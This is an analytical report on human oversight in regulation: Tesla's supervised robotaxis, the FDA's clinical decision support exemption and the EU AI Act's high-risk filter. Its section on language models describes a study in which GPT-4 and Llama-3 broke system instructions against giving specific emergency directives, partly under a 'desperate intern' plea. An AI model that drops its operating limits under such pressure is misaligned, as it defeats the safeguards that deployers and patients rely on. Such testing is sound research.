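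The evidence for having a driver in the car is better for emergencies. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo cars standing in traffic lanes and intersections, because they requested remote confirmation at dark traffic lights and Waymo's staff could not keep up with the requests. Tesla, which had drivers in its cars, reported that it completed every ride that day. The blackout is an example of a driver in the car being useful, though it proves little about ordinary driving.

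Tesla supported mandatory training for drivers and advance notice to passengers, and it said a driver should respect a passenger's request to have the car driven manually. But it rejected a Waymo proposal to require passengers' consent before every trip, arguing that a Level 2 driver must be the one who decides when to switch the system on. Tesla also called extending quarterly reporting to Level 2 ride services "burdensome," Electrek noted, while Waymo wanted broader reporting.

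Waymo also asked the CPUC to stop companies from marketing a Level 2 service as "driverless", "self-driving" or a "robotaxi". Tesla answered that California already had laws against misleading advertising and that the DMV could enforce them. The DMV had enforced them against Tesla two months before.

### The same company in Texas and Nevada

In the same filing in which it described its Bay Area cars as Level 2, Tesla wrote in a footnote that it had operated "an autonomous rideshare service" in Austin, Texas, since June 2025. (EVXL reads the filing as conceding that Austin also runs on Level 2, but the footnote points the other way.)

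Before launching its robotaxi service in Austin, Tesla had reported thousands of crashes involving Level 2 systems to the federal government and none involving automated driving, according to Electrek's *Tesla is trying to hide 3 Robotaxi accidents*. The Austin service launched with human safety monitors in the cars. Bloomberg's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) then counted 14 crashes reported from the service under an order that covers automated driving systems.

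Nevada provides a third label. In August 2026, its transportation regulator authorized Tesla to run up to 5,000 "fully autonomous vehicles" in the county around Las Vegas during the first year of its permit, and Waymo up to 1,000, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026).

These labels could both be correct, because a level applies to a feature rather than to a car or a company, and Tesla may run different software in Austin, or the same software within limits that Tesla knows well. But the presence of a human cannot explain why the labels differ, since Tesla put people in the cars in both cities. It gave them different roles. They monitored an autonomous service in Austin and are legally the drivers in San Francisco.

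The Texas service has also strengthened Widen and Koopman's argument about design intent. In 2021 Tesla could say that a driverless product was a distant hope. It now has one that it calls autonomous, which makes it harder to maintain that FSD (Supervised) is a separate product that will always need a driver. No California agency has adopted Widen and Koopman's argument.

### Crash reports to the federal government

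The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, has required companies since 2021 to report certain crashes involving Level 2 and automated driving systems. In both cases the duty applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025, sets these deadlines:

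| Result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an inflated air bag, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | No report | 5 days |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | No report | Monthly |
| Less damage, but the car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or an object | No report | Monthly |

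The 2025 amendment introduced the $1,000 threshold for less severe crashes and ended the monthly reports that companies had to file even when they had nothing new to report. Companies that violate the order risk civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

Whether a system is labeled driver assistance or automated driving affects which crashes a company must report. In September 2025, a Tesla in Austin turned into a parking lot and hit a metal chain at 6 mph (Electrek, 2026). Tesla had to report the crash under the automated driving rules because the car had struck an object. It would not have to report the same crash in its supervised San Francisco service if nobody went to the hospital and no air bag inflated. Comparing the 14 Austin crashes with the three that Tesla had reported from the Bay Area by October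 2025 therefore doesn't show that the supervised service is safer.

NHTSA's reason for the difference is the higher level of automation in Level 3–5 systems. There is also a practical reason. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that private owners have most of the Level 2 cars, and that a manufacturer may never hear of a crash unless the owner reports it. This is hardly a problem for a taxi fleet driven by the company's own employees, who could report even minor damage the same day.

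The federal order is clearer than California's rules on prototypes. It counts a prototype as an automated driving system if the company intends it to become one "in its mature form", whether or not a safety operator is present. This is close to the rule that Widen and Koopman wanted California to apply. But the definition does not help much if nobody checks how companies apply it. NHTSA sorts its published crashes by the type of system that the company reports, and it acknowledges that companies sometimes chose the wrong type under earlier versions of the order.

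Even in the stricter category, public information is limited. Companies do not have to report how many miles their cars drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from these data alone. They may also ask NHTSA to keep their crash descriptions confidential. For about a year, Tesla was the only operator of automated driving systems to black out every description, according to Electrek. In May 2026 it released all 17 descriptions, and in most of those crashes the automated system had not been at fault.

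### What a permit lets a regulator do

In November 2026, California's DMV banned Waymo's autonomous cars from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reported that the department considered the cars an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents. Fortune reported that several cars had driven into a construction closure and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt.

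Because Waymo needs the DMV's permission to operate, the department could restrict one kind of driving and leave the rest of the company's service running on city streets. It did not have to wait for an injury or prove that the cars had a defect.

In the advertising case against Tesla, by comparison, the advertisements began in May 2021, the DMV filed its accusations in November 2023, and it decided the case in December 2025. The DMV held in reserve a 30-day ban on selling cars, which would not have stopped anyone from using FSD on a freeway.

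Regulators can still act against Level 2 cars. NHTSA can investigate defects at any level of automation and order a recall. In March 2026 it stepped up an investigation covering about 3.2 million Teslas, having linked nine crashes, one of them fatal, to FSD's failure to detect that glare, fog or dust was impairing its cameras. But the investigation had opened in October 2024, and 17 months later it had still not led to a recall. The CPUC could also act against Tesla's charter-party permit, but it has less information because Tesla does not send it the reports that Waymo does.

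If one of Tesla's Bay Area cars had driven into the same construction closure, the DMV would have had no autonomous vehicle permit to restrict, and it would probably have first asked why the driver did not brake.

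## Clinical software that the FDA does not treat as a device

Congress exempted some clinical software from device regulation in the 21st Century Cures Act, enacted in December 2016. The Act added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, software that advises health professionals and meets four criteria is not a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cannot apply its device rules to it.

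Clinical software that the FDA does not treat as a device is called *non-device decision support*. The FDA's current guidance (2026) gives the example of a program that warns a doctor against prescribing a certain kind of beta blocker to a patient with asthma. The doctor can check the warning quickly and is free to ignore it, so there is little reason to regulate the program as strictly as a pacemaker.

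### What device status involves

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Before selling most moderate-risk devices, makers need the agency's clearance, which they usually get by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. High-risk devices need full approval, which requires more evidence. Device makers must also register with the FDA, follow quality management rules, and report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving their devices.

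A company that sells non-device decision support has none of these duties. It decides for itself that its software meets the four criteria, and it does not have to tell the FDA.

Device status guarantees less than patients may assume. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) summarizes a study of 1,357 FDA-authorized AI devices. The researchers could match just 34 of these to a registered prospective trial, and for just three had anyone measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or hospital readmission. Exempt software may therefore avoid only a fairly modest review. Its exemption from injury reporting may matter more. If a device seriously injures someone, its maker has to tell the FDA, but the agency must find out about injuries from exempt software in some other way.

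### The four criteria

Software is exempt only if it meets all of these:

1. The maker does not intend it to process a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. The maker intends it to display, analyze or print medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. The maker intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
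4. The maker intends it to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

Whether the limit on images and signals applies can depend on how often a measurement is taken. The FDA accepts a single blood glucose result as medical information but treats the readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. It also accepts a radiologist's written report, but not the scan itself. Software that would be a device if it read the scan can therefore escape device status by using the report instead.

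The recommendation criterion covers advice to doctors, nurses, pharmacists and many other licensed staff, but not to patients or their families. The FDA also reads it as excluding software that replaces or directs a professional's judgment. A ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat meets the criterion, but a specific diagnosis or an instruction to give a particular drug normally does not.

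Only the review criterion relies on supervision. A doctor who uses exempt software is a human in the loop, because the patient gets no treatment until the doctor orders it. But the criterion concerns only what the maker intends the doctor to be able to do. A product can meet it even if every doctor who uses it accepts every recommendation without reviewing it, as long as the maker intended doctors to review the recommendations and supplied the information they need to do so.

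### Showing the basis of a recommendation

The FDA recommends that makers identify the intended users and patients, list the data the software needs, and explain in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm. The software should also flag missing data and show relevant facts about the patient to the professional. Makers may take another approach if it still enables a review.

In two of the FDA's examples, this information determines whether a program is a device. Both programs, one for cancer and one for depression, rank treatments by comparing a patient's record with a database of clinical studies. The cancer program is not a device, because it identifies the full reports of the studies and points out which ones best match the patient. The depression program does neither, so it is a device, even if its rankings are just as good.

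An oncologist who reads the studies is better able to disagree with the ranking, but the cancer program would be exempt even if the oncologist were too busy to open them. In both examples the FDA adds that the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to assess the studies, but whether that is true depends on the hospital rather than the software company.

The FDA comes closest to asking for evidence about users when it writes, "In some cases, developers may need to perform usability testing." It kept this sentence unchanged from its earlier guidance and does not specify the cases. A usability test can show that doctors are able to find and understand an explanation, but not that they look at it during a night shift. A company could learn more by recording how often doctors reject a recommendation, or by planting known errors among real cases. Neither the statute nor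 the guidance requires these measures or any other evidence that clinicians review the recommendations.

The FDA does not inspect hospitals to see whether doctors check the software's advice, because it does not regulate how doctors practice medicine and a product's legal status can hardly depend on how each customer uses it. But these reasons don't explain why a company can claim the exemption without testing, before sale, whether typical doctors notice when its software is wrong.

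### The 2022 and 2026 guidance

The FDA (2022) issued its first final guidance on the four criteria in September 2022 and replaced it on January 6, 2026. Commissioner Marty Makary said the new version would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, called it unusual for the agency to make such changes without seeking public comment. The FDA reissued the document on January 29 to delete a leftover reference to time-critical decisions. The guidance is not legally binding, but it indicates to companies when the FDA is likely to act.

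| Subject | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Fails the recommendation criterion | Still fails it, but the FDA does not act if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software is otherwise exempt |
| A risk score for a disease | Fails the recommendation criterion | The FDA does not act on some scores |
| Time-critical decisions | Fail both the recommendation and review criteria | Fail the review criterion |
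| Information about a patient | The kind that clinicians normally discuss | Broader, if accepted sources support its relevance |
| Explanation of the method | A summary of the logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, in as much detail as suits the user |
| Usability testing | Perhaps "in some cases" | Perhaps "in some cases" |

The change for single recommendations relies on *enforcement discretion*, which means the FDA chooses not to enforce rules that still apply. Software that gives a doctor one answer is still legally a device, but while the policy lasts, its maker is spared the same work as the maker of an exempt product. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA can withdraw its discretion if it sees a need, which it could not do if it had accepted that such software meets the criterion.

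In 2022 the FDA cited automation bias to justify its stricter position. It argued that doctors are more likely to accept an answer without thinking when the software gives only one than when it gives a list. The 2026 guidance still warns of automation bias but omits that argument.

The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that under the old rule, developers seemed to need a list of options even when only one was appropriate. Adding poor options to a list does little to help a doctor think. The FDA already accepted ranked lists in 2022, so the Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* overstates the problem when it argues that the rule pushed developers toward unranked lists.

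Covington also notes that the FDA does not define when only one option is "clinically appropriate", so developers have to judge for themselves. The agency's examples suggest that it interprets the phrase broadly. One is software that recommends a specific antibiotic, although doctors can treat many infections with any of several drugs. Another is software that produces a risk score, which does not recommend any action.

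### Time-critical decisions

The FDA's 2022 guidance already treated time-critical software as a device under both the recommendation and the review criteria, although Covington describes time pressure as a new element of the review criterion in 2026. The FDA has now dropped time pressure from the recommendation criterion, but such software is still a device under the review criterion.

For example, the FDA will not enforce the device rules against a program that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for BNP, a hormone that the heart releases under strain. It will enforce them if the same program predicts the risk of an event in the next 24 hours.

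This distinction makes sense. A doctor who learns at a routine appointment that a patient has a high long-term risk can repeat the blood test, consult a guideline and reconsider next week. If the program warns of an event within a day, the doctor has much less time to question the warning and a strong reason to act on it.

The FDA sets no cutoff between the two cases, though another pair of examples narrows the gap a little. The FDA will leave alone software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, but not software that predicts death during the operation or hospital stay from near real-time measurements. A company whose model predicts heart attacks over the next two weeks has to guess how the FDA would treat it. The company may also be tempted to say that the model predicts "future" events and leave out the two weeks, which would make the product less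 useful to doctors and perhaps easier to sell without review.

### "Reviewed, revised, and finalized"

The FDA gives seven examples of single-answer software that it will not regulate, and all seven assume a human in the loop. In three of them, a professional is supposed to review, revise and finalize the output. In two more, a professional reviews it, and the remaining two offer something for the professional "to consider".

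One of the programs drafts a summary for a radiology report, including a diagnosis, from the radiologist's written findings about an image. The radiologist has just studied the image, so they can probably spot a bad summary quickly. A treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment, another of the examples, is harder to review because the professional has to weigh other illnesses, possible drugs and the patient's preferences.

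The FDA uses much the same words for both. It does not explain what a proper review involves or how anyone would notice if professionals approved every draft unchanged. For the seven programs, it also lists ten variants that it would still regulate. Each variant differs from the original in the data it uses or in the urgency of the decision, and none is a program whose users skip the review.

### The Epic sepsis model

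Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors have to treat quickly. Under both versions of the FDA's guidance, software that detects sepsis from patient records and alerts staff is a device. But hospitals were using such software well before 2022. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, offered its customers a sepsis model, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it without FDA review.

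In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, covering about 38,500 hospital stays. The model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, but it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about one alert in eight concerned a patient with sepsis. Epic objected that hospitals have to tune the model before using it, and later revised it.

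A doctor can review the basis of an alert and dismiss a false one, though that takes time and patience when seven out of eight are false. But doctors had no alert to review for the patients the model missed. The hospital could discover those errors only by comparing the model's output with the outcomes of thousands of patients, as the Michigan researchers did. Review by even a perfectly conscientious human in the loop is therefore a poor substitute for testing the software before sale, at least where the absence of an alert can mislead doctors.

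The FDA would now expect the maker of such a model to seek review, so the case is weak evidence of how well the current exemption works. Risk scores for opioid misuse may be better evidence. *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring and the need for transparent AI regulation* discusses NarxCare, which gives clinicians a proprietary score and has not gone through premarket review. The paper cites growing reports that patients have been refused pain treatment because of their scores, and it warns that clinicians may be unable to review the basis for a score independently. If they are unable to, NarxCare fails the review criterion. Companies don't have to apply for the exemption, so the FDA would have to notice the problem itself and act.

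### Language models as decision support

Conventional decision support gives a limited set of outputs, so its maker can check in advance that it offers lists of options rather than directives. But a large language model can answer almost any question in almost any form. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether instructions could keep two such models within the exemption.

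The researchers tested 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. They told each model that it was a decision support tool without FDA authorization, and that it must not replace a professional's judgment or give specific directives, especially in emergencies. They then asked for advice on preventive care, and after that on an emergency such as cardiac arrest, sepsis or stroke. They ran five clinical scenarios five times each, for 25 emergency answers per model.

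Both models stayed within the rules on preventive care, although Llama-3 sometimes began a forbidden answer and then replaced it with a refusal. In emergencies, all 25 of GPT-4's answers and 13 of Llama-3's gave the kind of specific diagnosis or treatment that would make the software a device. Adding 48 verbatim examples from the FDA's guidance did not change these overall rates. When the prompt was a plea from a desperate intern, GPT-4 gave device-like answers in 80% of cases with the short instructions and 68% with the long ones, while Llama-3 did so in 36% and 76%.

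Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate. That judgment seems too generous, because their selection of answers includes a suggestion from Llama-3 to give aspirin for an opioid overdose. But their main concern was the form of the answers, and even a clinically appropriate answer can break the rule. In a real emergency, an answer that named no treatment might do more harm than one that broke the rule.

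The experiment was small and the models are now old. Newer models may follow such instructions more reliably, but no one appears to have published a similar test of them. The emergency answers would still count as device-like under the 2026 guidance, but a single recommendation in a non-urgent case might now fall under enforcement discretion.

*From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026) argues that language models, if regulators take the review criterion seriously, fail its requirement that a doctor be able to review the basis of a recommendation. A model's explanation of its advice is another output and may not reflect how the model produced that advice. The model may also cite an invented study, or a real one that does not support the claim, and a doctor can catch these errors only by checking every source.

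The point about citations matters more in practice. A doctor can check a recommended dose against a trusted guideline without knowing how the model works internally, and the FDA accepts "AI/ML techniques" as a summary of a product's general approach. But if the doctor has to look everything up anyway, the software saves little time, and the doctor will be more tempted to skip the check.

Many general-purpose chatbots stay outside device regulation without using the exemption, because their makers disclaim any medical purpose. Such a disclaimer is harder to make for a product built for health questions. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that OpenAI's ChatGPT Health is an unregulated device because its intended use includes diagnosing users from their symptoms. OpenAI could not rely on the exemption for advice to patients, because no professional reviews it. In September 2026,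 MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

### Whether the 2022 guidance exceeded the statute

Software companies had wanted a broader exemption. In February 2023 the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, whose members include developers, health providers and patient groups, petitioned the FDA to withdraw the 2022 guidance. According to RAPS's *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance*, the coalition argued that the guidance violated the Cures Act and tried to regulate clinical practice, which is outside the FDA's authority. MedTech Dive reported that the coalition wanted the FDA to allow a single diagnosis or treatment pathway, and to stop automatically treating software as a device when a decision was urgent. Some companies, including the sepsis software maker Bayesian Health, welcomed the guidance's clarity.

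Senator Bill Cassidy backed the objection in a letter published by the Senate HELP Committee (2024), writing that the guidance "threatens to undermine the effective use of these tools". Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, also backed it, warning that device status could keep AI tools out of electronic health records, where they can draw on a patient's whole history, as RAPS reported. Barbara Evans, a law professor, filed a separate petition arguing that the guidance disregarded the First Amendment, according to BioWorld's *FDA's guidance for clinical decision support draws second request for withdrawal*.

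The coalition has a good argument about single recommendations. The statute exempts software that provides "recommendations", and Covington observes that the FDA seemed to put a lot of weight on the plural. But under American law, a plural in a statute also covers the singular unless the context suggests otherwise. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022) explains that an earlier FDA draft drew the line between software that "informs" clinical management and software that "drives" it, and that the final version abandoned this approach.

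The argument about urgency is weaker. The recommendation criterion does not mention time, but software can hardly enable an independent review if the professional has no time for one. The FDA's current position, which relies on the review criterion alone, therefore fits the statute better than its 2022 position. The current position may still be too broad, since a nurse can check some urgent alerts against a single laboratory result in seconds.

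A court might disagree with the FDA on either point. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. By using enforcement discretion for single recommendations, the FDA has given the industry much of what it asked for without conceding that it misread the law.

### Objections to the 2026 guidance

Commentators disagree about how much changed in 2026. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, concluded that the FDA had significantly relaxed its oversight, while Covington saw no fundamental shift toward deregulation. Covington is right that the FDA's reading of the statute has barely changed, but the FDA no longer requires a review for many single-answer products and risk scores, which matters more to developers.

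In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) expect many generative AI tools that suggest diagnoses to reach clinics without FDA vetting. They argue that safety depends on how much information a tool gives a doctor, and when, as well as on whether it explains its output. A long list of possible diagnoses may lead to needless tests, while a short one may omit the right diagnosis. They want controlled studies of how clinicians behave and trials that follow real decisions and patients, neither of which the exemption requires.

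Gonzalez and Newberger advise device companies and think the FDA has at times been too cautious about low-risk software, but they also warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses may endanger patients if the maker has not validated them properly. They ask whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of safety. The guidance recommends that makers describe their validation studies to the professional, but in practice this leaves a busy doctor to judge the quality of a study that the FDA would otherwise have examined.

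More autonomous products will reduce the doctor's role further. Goodman and Morgan point to a pilot in Utah, announced the same week as the guidance, in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions by itself. Doctors are "on the loop" and take over difficult cases, but the software has to identify those cases. Goodman and Morgan compare the doctor to a school principal who learns of trouble only when a student turns up at the office.

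In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that risk would depend on how far the software directs or replaces human action and on the consequences of a wrong output. This scale is more gradual than the exemption's yes-or-no test. But the discussion paper leaves open which generative AI products are devices, and the FDA stresses that it does not propose a policy change.

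The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Groups representing health providers were among those lobbying the agency. In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reported that these groups want technology companies to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. If doctors are poorly placed to evaluate devices that the FDA has reviewed, they are surely no better placed to evaluate exempt software that nobody else has checked.

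## What human involvement changes under the EU AI Act

A system built for one of the EU AI Act's listed uses does not leave the high-risk category just because someone checks its output. In the United States, by contrast, software that advises a doctor can stay outside device regulation partly because the doctor makes the final decision.

Human involvement can still reduce a company's obligations. It can help a provider show that a listed system does only minor work and so qualifies for the Article 6(3) filter. Two narrower clauses also depend on human involvement. One exempts some crime-prediction systems from a ban, and the other exempts some publishers from labeling AI-written text.

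### The list in Annex III

An AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III. The annex lists particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Under employment, for example, it includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, but normally not a chatbot that explains company policies to new employees.

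The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk" under the annex, because the listing depends on a system's intended purpose, which a reviewer does not change. A program that scores job applicants is intended to evaluate candidates, whether its scores trigger automatic rejections or go to a recruiter first. Similarly, the draft treats software as making decisions about existing employees even when a person "formally takes a decision, but significantly relies on the output".

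A provider cannot escape the high-risk list just by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service either. Under the draft, the European Commission would read the instructions, advertising, sales materials and technical documents together. If a company's terms forbid using its chatbot for hiring but its advertisements show the chatbot choosing between applicants, the chatbot would be high-risk. The SAE standard for cars has no such rule for companies that describe a product differently to different audiences.

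### The four conditions of the filter

A provider whose system is on the list can still declare it not high-risk if it meets one of the four conditions in Article 6(3):

- (a) It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories or finding duplicates.
- (b) It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, for example by polishing the language of a finished draft.
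- (c) It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. An example is software that checks whether a teacher's grades are consistent.
- (d) It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing or translating the documents that an official will read.

The filter is meant for systems that do not pose a significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Recital 53, in the Act's explanatory preamble, defines a system without material influence as one that does not affect the substance of a decision, and thereby its outcome, whether a human or a machine makes the decision.

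Taken literally, the "materially influencing" standard would exclude almost every system. Even a good index affects which document an official reads first, which may affect the decision. The draft guidelines avoid this problem by treating the four conditions as the whole test. An authority does not separately assess whether a system is risky, but it should read the conditions narrowly and in light of the standard. A genuine duplicate finder therefore passes even if some risk remains. A provider cannot exempt a scoring system by arguing that careful users make it harmless.

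A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Predicting how well people will do a job is profiling, but sorting them by age or height is not necessarily. Much of Annex III concerns software that evaluates people, so this exception keeps many of the systems that could do the most harm in the high-risk category.

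The exception also protects the people who supervise. The European Commission gives the example of software that compares recruiters' choices with past hiring patterns and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The comparison alone might meet condition (c), but the system is high-risk because it profiles the recruiters.

### How the filter entered the Act

The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, classed every system intended for a listed use as high-risk. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the EU's national governments, proposed excluding from that category systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. This was the first version in which a system's category depended partly on how much it contributed to a decision.

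In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed instead that a listed system be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk would have to notify an authority, which would have three months to object. In the final negotiations, the two institutions agreed on the four conditions and left out the three-month review.

In September 2023, more than a hundred civil society organizations, including European Digital Rights and Access Now, called for a return to the Commission's original approach because they feared that companies would decide for themselves whether the law applied to them. Parliament's lawyers also criticized the conditions then under negotiation. The final Act, published in July 2024, addresses some of these objections by including the profiling exception and requiring providers to document and register each use of the filter.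 But the provider still makes the first decision, and nobody has to approve it before the system goes on sale.

### When a person's role counts

Under the draft guidelines, the "type and degree of human involvement" can help show that a system's task is procedural or preparatory, or that the system only improves finished human work. But a provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Human involvement is evidence of what the software does, and it supports an exemption only if the software's own role is limited.

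If a recruiter lists the tasks and required qualifications for a job and software turns them into a job description, the European Commission considers this a narrow procedural task. If the software chooses the qualifications itself from a brief outline of the job, the system is high-risk, because those requirements affect who can get the job. A recruiter might read and approve the final text in both cases, but the classification depends on who chose the qualifications.

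The draft applies similar reasoning to each condition. Categorizing files can be a narrow procedural task, but scoring them, ranking them or labeling them "useful" or "less useful" is not, because it involves a value judgment. Condition (b) covers software that corrects or clarifies finished work, but not software that checks an official's decision and proposes a substantially different one, because that is no longer improving the official's result.

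Only condition (c) explicitly mentions human review. Under the draft guidelines, "proper" review must be meaningful and comprehensive, and the reviewer has to consider the evidence behind the original assessment as well as the software's output. The software should also explain the discrepancies it flags. If it flags a welfare decision as unusual, for example, an official who changes the decision without opening the file has not reviewed it properly.

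Under condition (d), software may give general information to an official, such as the relevant law or internal guidelines. Software that produces "a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case" plays a decisive role and is no longer preparatory. The American rule for clinical software is nearly the opposite, since it exempts recommendations if a professional can review the basis for them.

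### One hiring tool in three versions

Suppose a company sells software to recruiters who receive hundreds of applications for each job. It offers three versions, and a recruiter makes the final choice in all of them.

| Version | What the software does | Category under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | Copies details from CVs into a database that recruiters can search | Exempt |
| Ranking | Scores applicants against the job description and lists the top five | High-risk |
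| Recommending | Names one applicant to hire | High-risk |

The filing version closely matches one of the draft's own examples. The European Commission exempts it because organizing CVs does not materially affect who gets the job. (The draft calls this a narrow procedural task but cites condition (d), which covers preparatory ones. It also accepts that a single task can be both.)

In another of the draft's examples, software ranks applicants and recruiters "retain discretion to review, override, or supplement" the rankings. The system is still high-risk because its scores are a primary input to the recruiters' decision. It could rank women or disabled people lower, and a recruiter with hundreds of applications may never reach them. The draft has no example of software that recommends a single applicant, but the rule on specific recommendations plainly covers it. Scoring or recommending a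 person from their CV is also very likely profiling, so the filter would not apply anyway.

The recruiter's diligence does not affect the software's classification, because the provider has to classify it before any recruiter uses it. The ranking version is still high-risk if a recruiter reads every CV in full before opening the ranking. Nor does the filing version become high-risk because a recruiter always interviews the first name in the database.

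If the company had the recruiter pick five people first, and the software then scored all the applicants and pointed out better ones, the software would fail condition (b) because the result would be materially different. Condition (c) lets software compare a choice with earlier decisions, but not work out criteria from those decisions and propose a new assessment. An audit of past hiring decisions that uses only anonymized data would pass.

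The company also could not avoid the category by splitting the ranking version into parts. One program might extract each applicant's skills, a second count the matches with the job description, and a third sort the results. Each might look procedural, but the draft treats linked components as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. The same applies to AI agents that carry out a series of linked actions for a high-risk purpose. A component can keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and its output does not materially influence the decision.

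The draft is less clear about searching. It exempts a searchable CV database, but classifies a system as high-risk if recruiters enter criteria, such as years of experience, and the software finds matching people on professional websites and in the agency's own CV databases. In both cases a person enters requirements and the software returns names. One possible difference is that the second system produces a shortlist, whereas the first might return every applicant who matches. But search results have to appear in some order, and if the database puts the "most relevant" CVs at the top, it is ranking applicants too.

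The background-check example in the European Commission's draft may be the most useful. The software labels applicants as low, medium or high risk, and an employer may drop the high-risk ones before anybody reads their files. The Commission notes that "human review is formally part of the process", but that in practice the software heavily influences who advances. The oversight is therefore nominal, and the draft does not count it in the provider's favour.

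These guidelines are neither final nor binding. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline for the guidelines, and kept the consultation open until 23 July, according to its page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. It planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, but apparently had not done so as of early December. Even the final version will only be the Commission's interpretation, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

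### Providers classify their own systems

A provider that uses the filter must document its assessment before the system goes on the market. Under the draft guidelines, the document should describe the system's intended purpose, explain why the system falls under Annex III, identify the condition it meets, and explain why it does not profile people. The provider must also register the system in an EU database and show the document to the authorities if they ask for it.

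The Commission's 2025 proposal would have ended this registration. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept it, on the ground that registration "remains crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But providers no longer have to summarise in their entry why they consider the system not high-risk, or list the countries where it is available. They must still state which of the four conditions they rely on.

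An inspector can therefore still find the companies that use the filter, but can no longer tell from the register which of their claims look weak. To find out, the inspector has to request each assessment, which employers and job applicants have no right to do. Cutting the short summary seems not to have been worth what was lost, because the provider has already written a longer version and the cut cannot have saved much money.

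Under Article 80, a national authority must evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think the provider misclassified it. If the system turns out to be high-risk, the authority orders the provider to bring it into compliance by a deadline. The provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline or if it misclassified the system to circumvent the rules. Under the same article, authorities are to use the register when they decide what to check.

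Proving that a provider meant to circumvent the rules could be hard. A company can say that it read a vague condition generously, and that may well be true where the Commission's own examples are unclear, as they are on searching. An authority might argue that even an honest mistake breached the high-risk requirements and deserves a fine, but Article 80 gives the provider time to comply first. If a company that is caught only has to comply from then on, it loses little by trying the filter.

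Article 99 sets the maximum fine for breaching the high-risk requirements at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. The 2026 regulation extended the lower limit to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million now risks at most €3 million instead of €15 million.

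Even the maximum fine may not deter a small company. Suppose the firm in the earlier example, which could choose between €11,000 of ten-second review and €200,000 of compliance, has a turnover of €2 million. Its maximum fine is €60,000. Even if an authority imposed that fine every year, nominal review would cost the firm only €71,000 a year. An order to comply, or to take the system off the market, would worry the firm much more than the fine.

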